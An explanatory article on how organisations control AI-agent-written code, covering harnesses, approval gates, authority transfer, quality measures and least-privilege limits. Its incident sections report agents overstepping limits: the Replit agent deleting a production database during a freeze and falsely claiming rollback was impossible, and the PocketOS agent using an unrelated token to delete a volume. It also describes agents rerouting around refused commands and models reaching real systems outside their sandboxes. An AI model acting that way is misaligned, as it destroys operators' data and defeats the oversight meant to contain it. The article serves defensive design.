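# How organisations keep control of software that AI agents write and deploy

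## How agent-written software reaches users, and where control can sit

A coding agent is a large language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can read and edit files, run commands and react to the results. Programmers first used language models for suggestions and carried out each step themselves. Many companies now give an agent a written request and get back finished work, and some also let the agent add that work to the shared codebase. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an internal OpenAI product of about a million lines of code, none of it written by hand. Agents produced roughly 1,500 accepted changes in five months, under a team that began with three engineers. Nobody reads code carefully at that rate, so an organisation that works this way needs something besides line-by-line reading to decide what the software may do and when users get it.

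### The agent and its harness

*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes the loop in which an agent works. The model proposes an action, a surrounding program carries it out with a tool and returns the result, and the model proposes the next action, until it submits the task or the session ends. An agent might search a codebase for the word "payment", open the file it finds, change ten lines, run the tests, read the error message and change two of the lines again.

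The program surrounding the model is called the harness. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compares the source code of eleven coding agents and defines an agent as a model plus a harness. It divides the harness into seven parts: the loop, the connection to the model, the tools, memory and context management (what the model gets to see at each step), safety and permissions, coordination of helper agents, and ways for users to extend it. Any of these parts can be very small. Mini-SWE-Agent, a research system of about 100 lines, relies on cost and step limits for safety. OpenAI's Codex has policy rules, a language model that reviews requests for approval, and a sandbox that confines what commands can reach. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) includes control in its definition, along with the loop, the tools and the context. Its example is Claude Code, Anthropic's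 coding agent, which asks for confirmation before it runs a destructive command.

The division between model and harness matters because a model only produces text. Nothing happens to a file or a database until the harness acts on that text, so the harness is the first place where an organisation can stop an action. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) points out that an update to the harness can change an agent's behaviour a great deal while the model stays the same. A record that names only the model therefore leaves out part of what produced the code.

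In *Beyond the Agent Harness*, Hua (2026) uses "run" to mean one agent session, from when the task is assigned to when the session ends. People call it a software factory when many runs work through a continuing stream of tasks.

### One change, from request to production

Take an invented case. An online shop accepts card payments, but its support staff can return money only by logging in to the payment provider's website. The shop asks an agent to add refunds. The agent's work touches three parts of the codebase:

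- Payment code, which tells the provider to send money back to a customer's card.
- A database migration, meaning a script that alters how the live database stores its records. This one adds a table of refunds and a new "refunded" status for orders.
- A pipeline file. The pipeline, often called CI/CD (continuous integration and continuous deployment), is the automated sequence that builds, tests and releases each change. The file lists its steps, and the agent adds a step that runs migrations before each release.

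Mistakes in these places have different consequences. Faulty payment code can send the same refund twice. A migration is hard to reverse once it has run on real orders, because new records soon depend on it. A wrong line in the pipeline file can harm customers indirectly, by disabling the test that would have caught the double refund.

In Anthropic's *The AI-Native SDLC playbook*, a vendor's guide to the software development life cycle, the agent starts by writing a plan that lists which files will change, in what order, and which tests will prove the result. The engineer works through the plan with the agent until it is right, and Claude Code's plan mode blocks all edits until the engineer accepts it. For refunds, somebody may notice at this stage that the shop has never decided what to do about a partly shipped order. Such gaps are easy to miss. *Software Engineering in the Agent Era* (Wang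 and Liu, 2026) gives the example of a shop that adds an "expired" status for orders whose payment has timed out. In code this looks like one new value and a few extra branches, but somebody still has to decide what happens when a successful payment arrives after the timeout, and what happens to refunds already in progress.

The agent then edits files in an isolated copy of the codebase, runs the tests there and fixes any failures. When it has finished, it submits its edits as a proposed change, usually called a pull request, which stays separate from the shared codebase until a person or a rule accepts it.

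The change then enters the pipeline, where it must pass one or more gates. A gate is a point that a change cannot pass until it meets a stated condition, such as "all refund tests succeed". A gate is deterministic if ordinary code decides whether the change passes, so that the same input always gets the same answer. GitHub, the widely used code-hosting service, has a gate even before the tests. When its agent Copilot submits a change, the pipeline by default waits for a person to press a button, because pipeline jobs can hold passwords and other secrets. In March 2026, GitHub announced that administrators could remove this wait to get test results sooner (*Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows*). GitHub warns in its documentation that unreviewed code may then gain write access to the repository or reach those secrets.

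The refund code then goes to review. A review agent, which inspects changes and reports faults, may read it first, and a person may read it afterwards. Where a repository requires approvals, GitHub does not count the approval of the person who asked Copilot for the change, so a colleague has to approve it. The merge then makes the edits part of the shared codebase.

Code can be merged without reaching users. It usually goes next to staging, a private copy of the shop where the team can buy a jumper with a fake card and refund it. Production is the live system, which serves real customers and handles real money. Promotion means moving a change to a stage where it has greater consequences, such as from staging to production. Anthropic recommends letting the agent deploy freely in development but only prepare the release for production. A named release manager authorises the release, and a script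 blocks deployment until they do.

Software still needs monitoring after release. In the same guide, an ordinary script with no model in it compares a measure such as the error rate with its recent average. At one standard deviation from that average, the script logs the deviation. At two, it calls an agent with read-only access to diagnose the problem. At three, the agent may propose a fix or trigger a rollback that people approved in advance. A rollback would restore the shop's old code but would not recover money already sent to customers.

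Anthropic's guide is advice from a company that sells the tools. *Loop Engineering* (Pang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar path at MewDesign, a commercial design product where five kinds of agent handle planning, building, review, test release and the final tidying of records. One change took 8 hours 59 minutes from the written plan to a verified release in the test environment, including the time people took to answer. The system did not accept the first reply to the plan because it had extra text around the approval phrase, and the exact phrase arrived two hours later. The release agent also checked the identity and health of the running program, because a success code from the deployment system proves only that it accepted the request, not that the new version is serving users.

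Less than an hour after that test release, review of the same work led to a new version of the code. The earlier approval and test results lapsed with the old version, and a review agent stopped the change when it found that the available checks still referred to an earlier state. This is one episode from an audit of a few days' records by the system's main designer, but it shows that an approval can be tied to an exact version of the code and expire when that code changes. MewDesign also does not let agents handle database migrations, payment logic or production release on their own authority, so an agent there could not have completed the refund change alone.

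### Quality and control

Two questions apply throughout this sequence: whether the refund software is any good, and whether the shop is in charge of it. Quality means the software is fit to run in production: correct for its purpose, secure, maintainable, and built so that people can observe it and recover it when it breaks. Control means the organisation decides what runs, knows why it runs, and can stop or reverse it.

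Wang and Liu draw a similar line in formal terms. A finished piece of agent work is at first only a candidate. It becomes eligible when it passes the engineering checks, and accepted when the people with authority over the remaining risk agree to bear it. For a change *x*:

accepted(*x*) = eligible(*x*) AND every member of *K* has agreed to *x*

Here *K* is the set of people or offices whose consent this change requires. If the shop's heads of orders and of payments both belong to *K* for refunds, and only the head of orders has agreed, the change can't go ahead, however good the code is. Nor can their agreement make an untested change eligible. Eligibility is still only evidence of quality, because software can pass every check, receive everyone's consent and turn out to be bad.

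That happened to Anthropic in the spring of 2026, a fair example of control without quality. On April 16 the company added an instruction to Claude Code's standing prompt to make its answers shorter. Combined with other prompt changes, the instruction made the agent's code worse, and Anthropic withdrew it on April 20. An earlier change had introduced a bug that left the agent with less and less memory of why it had taken its previous steps. According to Anthropic's account, quoted in ice-ice-bear (2026), that change "made it past multiple human and automated code reviews" and several kinds of test. Anthropic had chosen to make each of these changes, and it could eventually trace the damage to them and undo it. It had begun to investigate users' complaints in early March, but at first it could not reproduce the faults through its own use of the product or its evaluations.

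Good software released without control is harder to notice, because nothing has to go wrong. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives a first-hand account of a queue meant to hold an agent's actions until a person approved them. Some of the scripts behind it let actions through when a required component was missing, and the system could report an action as approved when it had bypassed the person. An approval step provides control only if the person's answer can change what happens next. Without that, sound actions can get through as easily as harmful ones. If flawless refund code reached the shop's customers this way, they would get their money, but nobody could say who had decided that the shop should start offering refunds.

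A better model may well write better refund code, but that does not by itself give the shop more control over what runs. Adding a second approval does not fix a bad change, either.

### Authority transfer

*From Assistance to Agency* (Barnes, Ghaleb and Hassan, 2026) argues that the central problem with agents in the pipeline is the design of authority transfer. Authority transfer is the delegation of operational decisions from human-controlled pipelines to agents, under stated constraints and with some way for people to override or undo what the agent did. The paper distinguishes two kinds of authority that an organisation might hand over. Data-plane authority is the power to act inside the pipeline, for example to write a patch or rerun a test. Control-plane authority is the power to change the pipeline's own rules: its configuration, approval gates and deployment policy.

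Most of the refund work happens in the data plane. The agent writes payment code, runs the tests, and reruns one that failed because the network dropped. The pipeline file belongs to the control plane, even though the edit may be a single line. Once that line takes effect, every later release runs migrations automatically, including releases unrelated to refunds whose authors don't know about the new step. Barnes and colleagues rank control-plane safety as the most urgent research problem because one compromised modification there can affect every later release.

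The migration fits the scheme less well. As a script inside a proposed change, it counts as data-plane work because it doesn't alter the rules, but it could damage every order the shop has taken. The division shows whether an agent can change the rules the organisation uses to judge its work, but it is a poor guide to how much harm a single action can do. A shop that protected only its pipeline files would therefore leave its database exposed.

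In May 2026 Barnes and colleagues reported that no publicly documented system they examined let agents change deployment policies, approval gates, rollback thresholds or pipeline definitions without human approval. They examined research prototypes and the public documentation of products from GitHub, GitLab, Amazon, Google, Datadog and others, and consulted some of that documentation as early as February. They chose representative examples and did not review the field systematically. They also acknowledge that vendors' documentation can be incomplete or influenced by marketing.

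Agents already write some control-plane changes. *When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations* (Ghaleb, 2026) counted 2,383 changes to pipeline configuration among 33,580 agent-written pull requests on GitHub, about 7%. Of these, 67.8% were merged, compared with 71.8% of the rest. In the software factory studied in *Instant Software Factories* (Jiang and Lysenko, 2026), agents wrote 40 of the 58 changes to pipeline files, and humans reviewed them. Both results are compatible with the May finding, which concerns approval.

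OpenAI's internal product is harder to reconcile with the May finding. Lopopolo reported in February 2026 that agents there write the pipeline configuration and release tooling, that they often merge their own changes, and that human review is optional. Lopopolo describes no pipeline change that went in without a person's approval, but those working rules would allow one. The project is not among the systems that Barnes and colleagues cite. Commercial products have also changed since May. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (September 2026) describes a feature that lets an AI reviewer's approval count towards the number a repository requires. The feature is off by default, and administrators choose which file paths it covers. The shop could let Copilot approve the page with the "Refund" button and keep the payment code and the pipeline file for people. It could also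 let Copilot approve a wider set of files. The May finding is best read as a description of what vendors documented then, and Barnes and colleagues themselves expect pressure on the boundary, since agents' authority can grow in small steps.

They also observe that the safety of these systems comes almost entirely from the controls around the agent rather than from guarantees about the agent itself. A change usually passes through these controls in the same order. First, limits on the harness determine what the agent can reach while it works, such as a test database but not live customer records. Automatic checks then run on the proposed change, and a review agent inspects it. A person approves the merge, the release or both. Finally, in a staged release, the shop turns on refunds for a small share of its customers, watches what happens, and either extends the feature to everyone or withdraws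 it.

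## How far agents' output falls short of production quality

The more often an agent's changes are unfit to ship, the more of them those controls have to catch. Researchers have studied this by measuring how many more releases developers publish after adopting agents, how much of an agent's code people keep, and how often maintainers would accept an agent's change that passes the project's tests.

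### From more code to more releases

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers, combining their public activity with Microsoft's records of who used its Copilot tools. They distinguish three generations of tool: autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; interactive agents, which edit files while the developer watches; and autonomous agents, which take an assigned task and submit a pull request.

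The researchers matched each adopter with a similarly active developer who never adopted the tool, and used that developer's figures from exactly one year earlier. They chose the earlier year because a developer with no public sign of using AI in 2025 might well have been using it privately. Each effect below is a change from the developer's own average before adoption, measured 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, when the first burst of experimenting has passed. A commit is a saved set of edits, and "projects" counts the separate repositories a developer contributed to.

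| | Lines changed | Commits | Pull requests | Projects | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | +228% | +36% | +11% | +14% | +10% |
| Interactive agents | +741% | +109% | +65% | +26% | +20% |
| Autonomous agents | +658% | +34% | +72% | +14% | not estimated |
| All three together | about +1,630% | about +180% | about +150% | about +50% | about +30% |

The bottom row is the sum of the three rows above it, not the effect of autonomous agents. The 30% for releases includes nothing from autonomous agents, which can't publish a release themselves. The effect of interactive agents on releases, 20% overall, varied by tool. Adopters of Claude Code published 29% more releases, while the estimates for GitHub's interactive agent and OpenAI's Codex were close to zero.

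Some of the measured gain may come from people picking up new tools when they are busy. To test this, Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on two products without AI. A paid GitHub plan had no lasting effect on commits, and Docker, a tool for packaging software, was associated with a 23% rise, far below the 109% for interactive agents.

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinkage from left to right with a weak-link model. Each stage combines what the previous stage delivers with effort of its own, such as reviewing, integrating and deciding, and neither can easily replace the other. Demirer told MIT Sloan that some of the bottlenecks are mechanical tasks that people have to finish because AI is bad at them. If the output of one stage grows by a factor *A* while effort at the next stage stays fixed, the next stage's output grows by

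*G*(*A*) = [*θA*^*ρ* + (1 − *θ*)]^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*

Here *θ* is how strongly a stage's output responds to input from the previous stage, and *σ* is how easily that input can substitute for effort. The values that best fit the autocomplete results are *θ* = 0.75 and *σ* = 0.25, which gives *ρ* = −3. Applied stage by stage to the 3.28-fold rise in lines, the formula predicts 54% more files (51% measured), 30% more commits (36%), 19% more pull requests (11%), 13% more projects (14%) and 9% more releases (10%).

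If *A* grows without limit, *G* approaches 0.25^(−1/3), about 1.59. An unlimited supply of code would therefore raise the next stage's output by at most 59% if people at that stage kept working as before. The researchers call the model highly stylised, and fitting two adjustable numbers to five results is weak evidence for it. For interactive agents, the model predicts much smaller gains in files, commits and pull requests than the data show. The researchers read this as a sign that agents help at those later stages too.

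Code may also go unreleased because reviewers have no time for it or the developer has nothing new worth releasing, so none of this shows that the code was bad. Demirer and colleagues could judge quality only indirectly, from how much people used new software. On Apple's App Store, the number of new apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. The total number of ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed roughly level, and the share of apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%. The data don't show whether many of the extra apps are poor or people have no attention left for them.

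The GitHub figures cover public repositories and developers who adopted agents in 2025. Among early adopters of Claude Code, the effect on commits rose sharply when a better model was released that November, so the numbers for current models may be quite different. I put more weight on the pattern than on any single percentage.

 

DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery, surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals in 2025. Organisations that used more AI delivered changes faster, but their delivery was less stable, according to *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026), a review of the evidence on agents in software development. The survey can't show that AI caused the instability, but the result is consistent with the idea that writing code faster puts more strain on testing and release.

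In early 2025 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had 16 experienced developers complete 246 tasks in mature codebases they knew well. The developers expected AI to speed them up, but it made them 19% slower. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), newer models appear to speed developers up, but the trial method has become unreliable because developers opt out. The 19% figure is too old to describe current agents.

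### How much of the code people keep

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) measures how much agent-written code developers keep. It uses data from Entire, a tool that some developers install to record their sessions with an agent and link each one to the code they finally committed. By September 2026 the dataset had almost 18,000 sessions from 707 public repositories. The researchers replayed the agents' edits in sequence and checked which lines survived. Of all the lines that agents wrote, 59.4% reached a commit, people deleted about 30%, and agents rewrote some themselves. The researchers checked 100 of the deletions by people by hand, and in 92 cases the code had not come back in any form.

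The first version of the dataset, released in April with about 6,000 sessions, gave a survival rate of 44.3%. Better agents may explain part of the rise, but the sample also changed. The number of repositories more than tripled, and Claude Code's share of sessions fell from 85% to 69%.

The survival rate probably overstates how well the agents do, because the data excludes sessions that developers abandoned without committing anything. Code that survives also isn't necessarily good. In 41% of sessions, the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code, which is known as vibe coding. People kept 65% of the agent's lines in those sessions, compared with 56% in sessions where person and agent both contributed. Yet the vibe-coded commits introduced 0.47 security findings per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 for shared work and 0.12 where people wrote all the code.

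Those counts came from Semgrep, a program that searches code for known dangerous patterns. Its findings are not confirmed vulnerabilities, and the three groups may have been building different kinds of software. Still, if people were checking less, one would expect more code to survive and more security findings. Baumann and colleagues also suggest less checking as a possible explanation for the survival rate. Vibe coding grew from under 20% of sessions in February to over 50% in recent months.

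In the Claude Code sessions, users corrected the agent's work, rejected it or reported that it was broken after roughly 46% of prompts. The agent stopped to ask a question in only about 3% of turns. Both rates are approximate because a language model did the labelling. Most sessions ended well, with 87.5% scoring at least 50 out of 100 from the model that graded them. But because users intervened so often, much of that success was the joint work of agent and user, and it is weak evidence of what the agent would have delivered alone.

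With that help, agents can contribute to very large amounts of accepted work. Epoch AI, a research group, examined 7,524 pull requests merged into OpenAI's public Codex repository between April 2025 and June 2026. It asked three frontier models how long an experienced engineer without AI would need to reproduce each one. On a small but growing share of the days when someone contributed, the models' estimates for that person's merged work totalled more than 24 hours. The estimates cover one repository at a company that builds coding agents, and they concern merged code rather than released products. They do show that some days can be very productive even when the average survival rate is low.

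### Why passing the tests is not enough

An agent's statement that it has finished is weak evidence that its work is correct. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes 1,750 runs by four models on 50 tasks. One of the models submitted work in every trial, but only 44% of its trials passed an outside check. Tests are better evidence, and most benchmarks for coding agents rely on them. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, contains 500 real problem reports from open-source projects. The agent proposes a fix for each, and a program runs tests on it.

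METR (2026) studied whether maintainers, the people who decide what enters such a project, would accept the fixes that pass the tests. Four maintainers of three Python projects reviewed 296 changes written by AI and 47 written by people that the projects had merged, without being told which were which. They accepted only 68% of the human changes, so METR scored the models relative to that rate. For example, a model whose changes were accepted 34% of the time would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. On average, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automatic grader.

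Some of the rejected changes were verbose or ignored the project's standards. Others fixed the reported problem but broke something else, and some passed the tests without fixing the problem at all. Claude Opus 4 failed the tests less often than its predecessor, but many of the changes that passed fell short on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly on code quality.

METR does not conclude that agents are incapable of acceptable work. Each agent had one attempt and could not respond to comments, whereas human developers usually revise their changes after review. The maintainers also worked without their usual automatic checks, but METR asked them to overlook missing tests, which helped the agents. Several generations of models have since replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest in the study, so "roughly half" describes the agents of 2024 and 2025.

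Newer benchmarks are designed to include the maintainer's judgement in the score. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, from June 2026, presents 150 tasks, each with a list of faults that would make a maintainer refuse the change. Any one of these faults reduces the task's score to zero. On the 50 hardest tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 13.4% and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%. Cognition sells its own coding agent, Devin, and picked these tasks for their difficulty. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes a later edition that also gives zero to runs that unfairly looked up a solution online. Stronger models and a second version of the benchmark have appeared since, so these scores only show how models performed in mid-2026.

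Test scores can understate the quality of agents' work as well as overstate it. Bhati cites an OpenAI audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that one frontier model did not solve consistently. The auditors found serious faults in the tests or the problem description in 59.4% of those tasks.

Even a benchmark that graded every solution correctly would cover only part of the work of producing and running software. Bhati points out that a benchmark usually starts with a well-formed task and ends when the tests pass. But a company starts with incomplete requirements and remains responsible for the software after it is running.

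The shop never decided what to do about partly shipped orders, so no test covers them. An agent that doesn't ask will pick a rule, and the tests it writes will probably confirm that rule. The warehouse software may also mishandle the new "refunded" status, since it has only handled the old ones. Small benchmark tasks reveal little about such problems, because the human fixes in METR's sample changed about 17 lines on average, while refunds involve payments, the database and the release pipeline.

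Security needs its own tests, because a test can confirm that a refund reaches the right card without checking whether a customer can request one for somebody else's order. Tests can also miss maintenance problems. If the agent copied the price calculation instead of reusing it, both copies will give the same answer until someone changes the tax rate in only one of them. In operation, a slow response from the payment provider will make the shop's software repeat its request, and the customer may get the money twice. The team needs an alarm for this and a way to switch refunds off.

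Larger tasks contain more of these decisions, and agents still have more trouble with very long ones.

### Counting finished changes and the cost of checking them

Bhati proposes two measures of how far a candidate change is from a finished one. Bhati offers them as suggestions for others to test and presents no data from an organisation that has used them.

A production-qualified change is one that has passed every gate its type of change requires. For a change *i* with a set of required gates *G*ᵢ:

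PQCᵢ = the product, over every gate *g* in *G*ᵢ, of 1 if *i* passes *g* and 0 if it fails

A change is qualified only if it passes every gate. The set of gates can vary with the risk, so a spelling correction on the help page might need to pass one gate and a change to the refund code six. A qualified change resembles Wang and Liu's eligible change, but its purpose is to measure output. An organisation counts its qualified changes over a week or a month instead of counting commits or pull requests.

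Suppose agents submit 100 changes, and each must pass three gates with pass rates of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. If the gates are independent, meaning that passing one says nothing about the chance of passing another, then

100 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 50.4

If the gates reject changes independently, about 50 changes pass them all, even though no single gate rejects more than 30% of the changes it checks. Real gates are rarely independent. As many as 70 changes could pass if the worst ones tend to fail at every gate, but only 40 would pass if every failure fell on a different change. An organisation should therefore count the changes that pass every gate instead of multiplying the gates' separate pass rates.

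The count is also only as reliable as the gates. Removing a gate can never lower the count, so a team could improve its figures by testing less. Bhati warns against using the measure to score individual developers, because doing so would encourage gaming and penalise people who work on difficult, high-risk systems.

The second measure, the verification tax, compares the cost of checking and repairing changes with the cost of generating them:

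verification tax = (CI + review + security + rework) / generation

CI is the cost of running the automated pipeline. Generation includes the cost of the model, the context supplied to it and running the agent. Say the 100 changes cost $2,000 to generate, and the organisation spends another $500 on the pipeline, $2,000 on review, $500 on security and $1,000 on rework. Assurance comes to $4,000, so the tax is 4,000 / 2,000 = 2. This means the organisation spends two dollars on checking and fixing code for each dollar it spends on generating it. In total it pays $6,000 for about 50 qualified changes, or roughly $120 each, compared with $20 to generate each candidate.

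Figures from SWE-chat suggest that the tax could easily be higher. Baumann and colleagues found a median AI cost of $2.71 per 100 committed lines in vibe-coded sessions and $0.92 in sessions where the person and agent shared the writing. If an engineer's time costs a dollar a minute, spending ten minutes reviewing 100 vibe-coded lines costs $10, a tax of about 3.7 times the AI cost before any spending on tests, security or rework.

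A high tax can mean that the agent produces weak changes, that the checks are inefficient, or that the work is risky enough to justify expensive checking. The tax can also rise when the total cost falls. If a cheaper model halved the generation cost in the example and nothing else changed, the tax would rise from 2 to 4 while the total bill fell from $6,000 to $5,000.

A low tax is not reassuring by itself either. If the shop dropped its security checks, the tax would fall from 2 to 1.75. Bhati counts the cost of incidents in a separate formula for the total cost of delivery, so money lost to a fraudulent refund would not raise the tax.

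## Limits on what an agent can reach while it works

Pipeline runs, reviews and security checks examine a change after the agent has finished it. But the agent also runs commands while it works, and one of these could delete a database before anyone opens the pull request. Organisations therefore limit what each run can access, usually by applying the principle of least privilege, which gives a run only the access its task needs and only for as long as it needs it.

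### The limits around one run

For the refund task, the shop's agent has to read code, edit files, run tests and create tables in a database. It doesn't need access to real orders or the live payment account, or permission to release anything.

An isolated workspace is a container or virtual machine with its own copy of the codebase. If the agent wrecks it, the shop can throw it away and start another. The workspace should connect to a test database of invented orders and to the payment provider's test mode, where fake cards move no money. But isolation doesn't protect outside systems that the agent has the credentials to enter. If the workspace holds the password to the live database, the agent can still reach every customer's order.

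Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that give a program access to a service. A narrow credential allows only certain operations on one service in one environment, such as reading the orders table in staging. A short-lived credential expires after perhaps an hour, so a copy left in a file soon becomes useless. Network limits restrict the workspace to a list of approved addresses, such as the test database and the provider's test service, which makes it harder for an agent to send code or secrets elsewhere.

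The list of allowed tools determines which operations the model can request. If the list includes a general shell, rather than only narrow tools such as a test runner, it restricts very little by itself, because a shell can run any command. Many harnesses therefore support pre-execution hooks, which are scripts that the harness runs after the model proposes a command and before the command starts. The hook receives the command and returns an instruction to run it, refuse it or ask a person.

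### One deletion, from proposal to outcome

Suppose the refund migration fails in testing because an earlier attempt left a half-built table behind, and the agent proposes to delete the database and rebuild it. That is sensible on a test database but disastrous on the live one, and the text of the command can be identical.

1. The model proposes the command.
2. The harness checks the tool. If the agent has no shell and no database tool, the request fails here.
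3. The hook examines the command, along with the address and account it would use. The shop's rule might allow deletion of the temporary test database, refuse deletion in production and send any unclear case to a person.
4. If the hook allows the command, it runs inside the workspace. Should the hook have misjudged the address, the network limits still block a connection to the live database.
5. If a connection gets through anyway, the database server checks the account's rights. An account without the right to delete gets an error.

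The deletion can go through on the test database without anyone being notified. Occasionally the shop may want to delete a live database, for instance after moving to a new one. The hook then escalates the request to a person, who sees the exact command, its target and the date of the last backup. If that person approves, the system can issue a credential that works only for this operation and then expires.

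After a refusal, the run continues. The harness returns the error to the model, which may ask for help or propose another route to the same result, such as a migration that drops the tables one at a time, a script that it writes and then runs, or a request to the hosting company's API, the interface through which programs send the company instructions. A hook that searches for the words "drop database" could miss all of these. The network limits and the account's rights do not depend on recognising a dangerous command, so they protect better against routes that nobody foresaw.

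### Written instructions and missing credentials

The shop could also write "do not touch production" in the agent's instructions. This is worth doing because it should make dangerous attempts rarer, but it doesn't block them. The model may mistake production for staging or give the instruction too little weight late in a long session, and anyone who can edit the instruction file can remove it. If the workspace has no way to obtain a production credential, a command mistakenly aimed at production fails every time.

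Written instructions can also misstate what an agent can reach. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four incidents in which Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the environment to the open internet.

#### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin was building an app for SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses, with an agent from Replit, a service that builds apps from users' descriptions. After nine days, the agent deleted the production database, which held records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. According to SaaStr, the agent had kept changing code during a freeze, when nobody may alter the software, despite eleven warnings in capital letters.

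The agent had ordinary write access to the database. Replit was using the same database for preview, testing and production, as heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reported, so the connection the agent needed for development also gave it access to the live data. There was no separate production credential for Lemkin to withhold. The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible, but he recovered the data.

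Replit's chief executive announced separate development and production databases, better rollback and a mode in which the agent can only plan, according to Fortune (2025). Replit now states in its documentation that the agent cannot modify the production database. For most apps, the agent can still read live data through a read replica, a regularly updated copy that accepts no changes. The app finds its database through a setting that has the same name in development and production but a different value in each. Code the agent runs in development therefore connects to the development database by default, without the model having to distinguish between the two.

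The agent can still affect the production database indirectly. When a user publishes the app, Replit applies the agent's structural changes to that database, and a change that removes a column also deletes its contents. Replit flags such changes, lets the user test the app on a migrated copy and waits for approval, so someone can now refuse a deletion that would previously have happened immediately. Enforcing a code freeze was harder, and SaaStr doubted that the planning mode would truly do it.

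#### PocketOS, April 2026

Nine months later another company lost a production database, even though its agent was working in a separate staging environment. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, Crane describes the loss at PocketOS, Crane's company, whose software runs car-rental businesses. The coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, hit a credential mismatch during a routine task and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume, the virtual disk that holds a database. In an unrelated file, the agent found a token that PocketOS had created for managing web domains. It used the token to send a single deletion request to Railway, the hosting company, and the data was deleted within nine seconds.

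The agent's standing rules forbade destructive commands unless the user requested them. The rule the agent later quoted was about git, the tool that tracks versions of code, so it did not literally cover a request to a hosting company, although its intention was clear. The agent also wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of what caused its action, but both companies' accounts make clear which permissions were available. Crane concluded that "system prompts are advisory, not enforcing" and that the limits must be built into the API and the token system.

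Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives Railway's side. The token had access to everything in the account. Users could undo a deletion made on Railway's website for 48 hours, but a deletion through the API took effect at once. Railway has since added the same 48-hour delay to API deletions, and it now delays deleting backups too. Railway also recovered the data, but PocketOS had already restored a three-month-old backup by then.

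Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replies that customers could already restrict a token to one project or environment, but that Railway had not made this option obvious. Restricting a token to staging would have protected production from it. That might not have helped here, because this token was for managing the live site's domains, which requires access to production. For that job PocketOS needed a token that could change domains but not delete volumes.

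Railway also offers agents a connection with short-lived tokens, access only to projects the user selects and a fixed set of tools. An agent can still misuse a permitted tool, so Abdelwahab's claim that an agent cannot go rogue there is too strong. The PocketOS agent did not use that connection and instead called the API directly with a token from the disk. Offering a safe connection therefore helps only if the organisation also removes the unsafe ones.

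#### Amazon, December 2025

The Amazon case is less clear because the public accounts conflict. The *Financial Times*, citing four unnamed people, reported that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, was involved in a 13-hour interruption, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*. According to CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*, the newspaper reported that Kiro decided to "delete and re-create the environment".

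Amazon replied that the cause was user error, not AI, and that somebody had misconfigured a role (a named set of access rights). It told CRN that the involvement of AI tools was a coincidence. The interruption affected only the service that shows customers their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and Amazon received no customer enquiries about it. Amazon called the report of a second incident entirely false.

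By Amazon's own account, the access came from a misconfigured role. Its new safeguards include mandatory peer review for production access, which suggests that a second person's check was missing before. An Amazon spokesperson said in PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool* that Kiro requests authorisation by default, but that users configure which actions it may take. Amazon's statement gives no details of what the role allowed or whether Kiro requested authorisation that day. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have caused the same interruption, which is a reason to fix the role whichever account is correct.

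Models have sometimes reached beyond their test environment. In the four incidents that Anthropic examined, Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. Better models may make such incidents rarer, and *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports progress of that kind in a model that Anthropic released in November. But a company that starts thousands of runs a week should expect even a rare failure to happen eventually.

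### One decision across five layers

Railway's API received a valid token and carried out a valid request, but it had no information showing that the request came from an agent with a small job in staging. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, June 2026) proposes a design that would bring such facts together before an action takes place.

A plane here is a layer of control. The reasoning plane makes the decision by applying written policy to the chain of people and agents behind the request, the agent's current plan, the state of the session and the earlier decisions. Despite its name, it is not a language model. Four other planes carry out the decision. The network plane controls which services the agent can contact, the identity plane issues its credentials, the endpoint plane checks the machine it runs on, and the data plane limits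 which records it can retrieve.

The chain matters because agents hand work to other agents. Tallam requires each link to receive no more authority than the link before it. If *K*ᵢ is the set of permissions at link *i*, then *K*ᵢ₊₁ must be a subset of *K*ᵢ, and the authority of the last agent is

*K*\* = *K*₀ ∩ *K*₁ ∩ … ∩ *K*ₙ

leaving out any permission that has expired. An engineer at the shop may read code, edit it, run tests and deploy. The engineer gives the coding agent the first three permissions, and the coding agent gives a helper only reading and testing. The intersection is reading and testing, so the helper cannot deploy even though the engineer who started the work can. If every hand-over follows the subset rule, the intersection simply equals the last set. Computing it still catches a link that somebody configured wrongly.

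The system can step in at seven mediation points:

| Mediation point | In the deletion example |
|---|---|
| Plan formation | The agent plans to rebuild the database |
| Context retrieval | It requests information about the existing tables |
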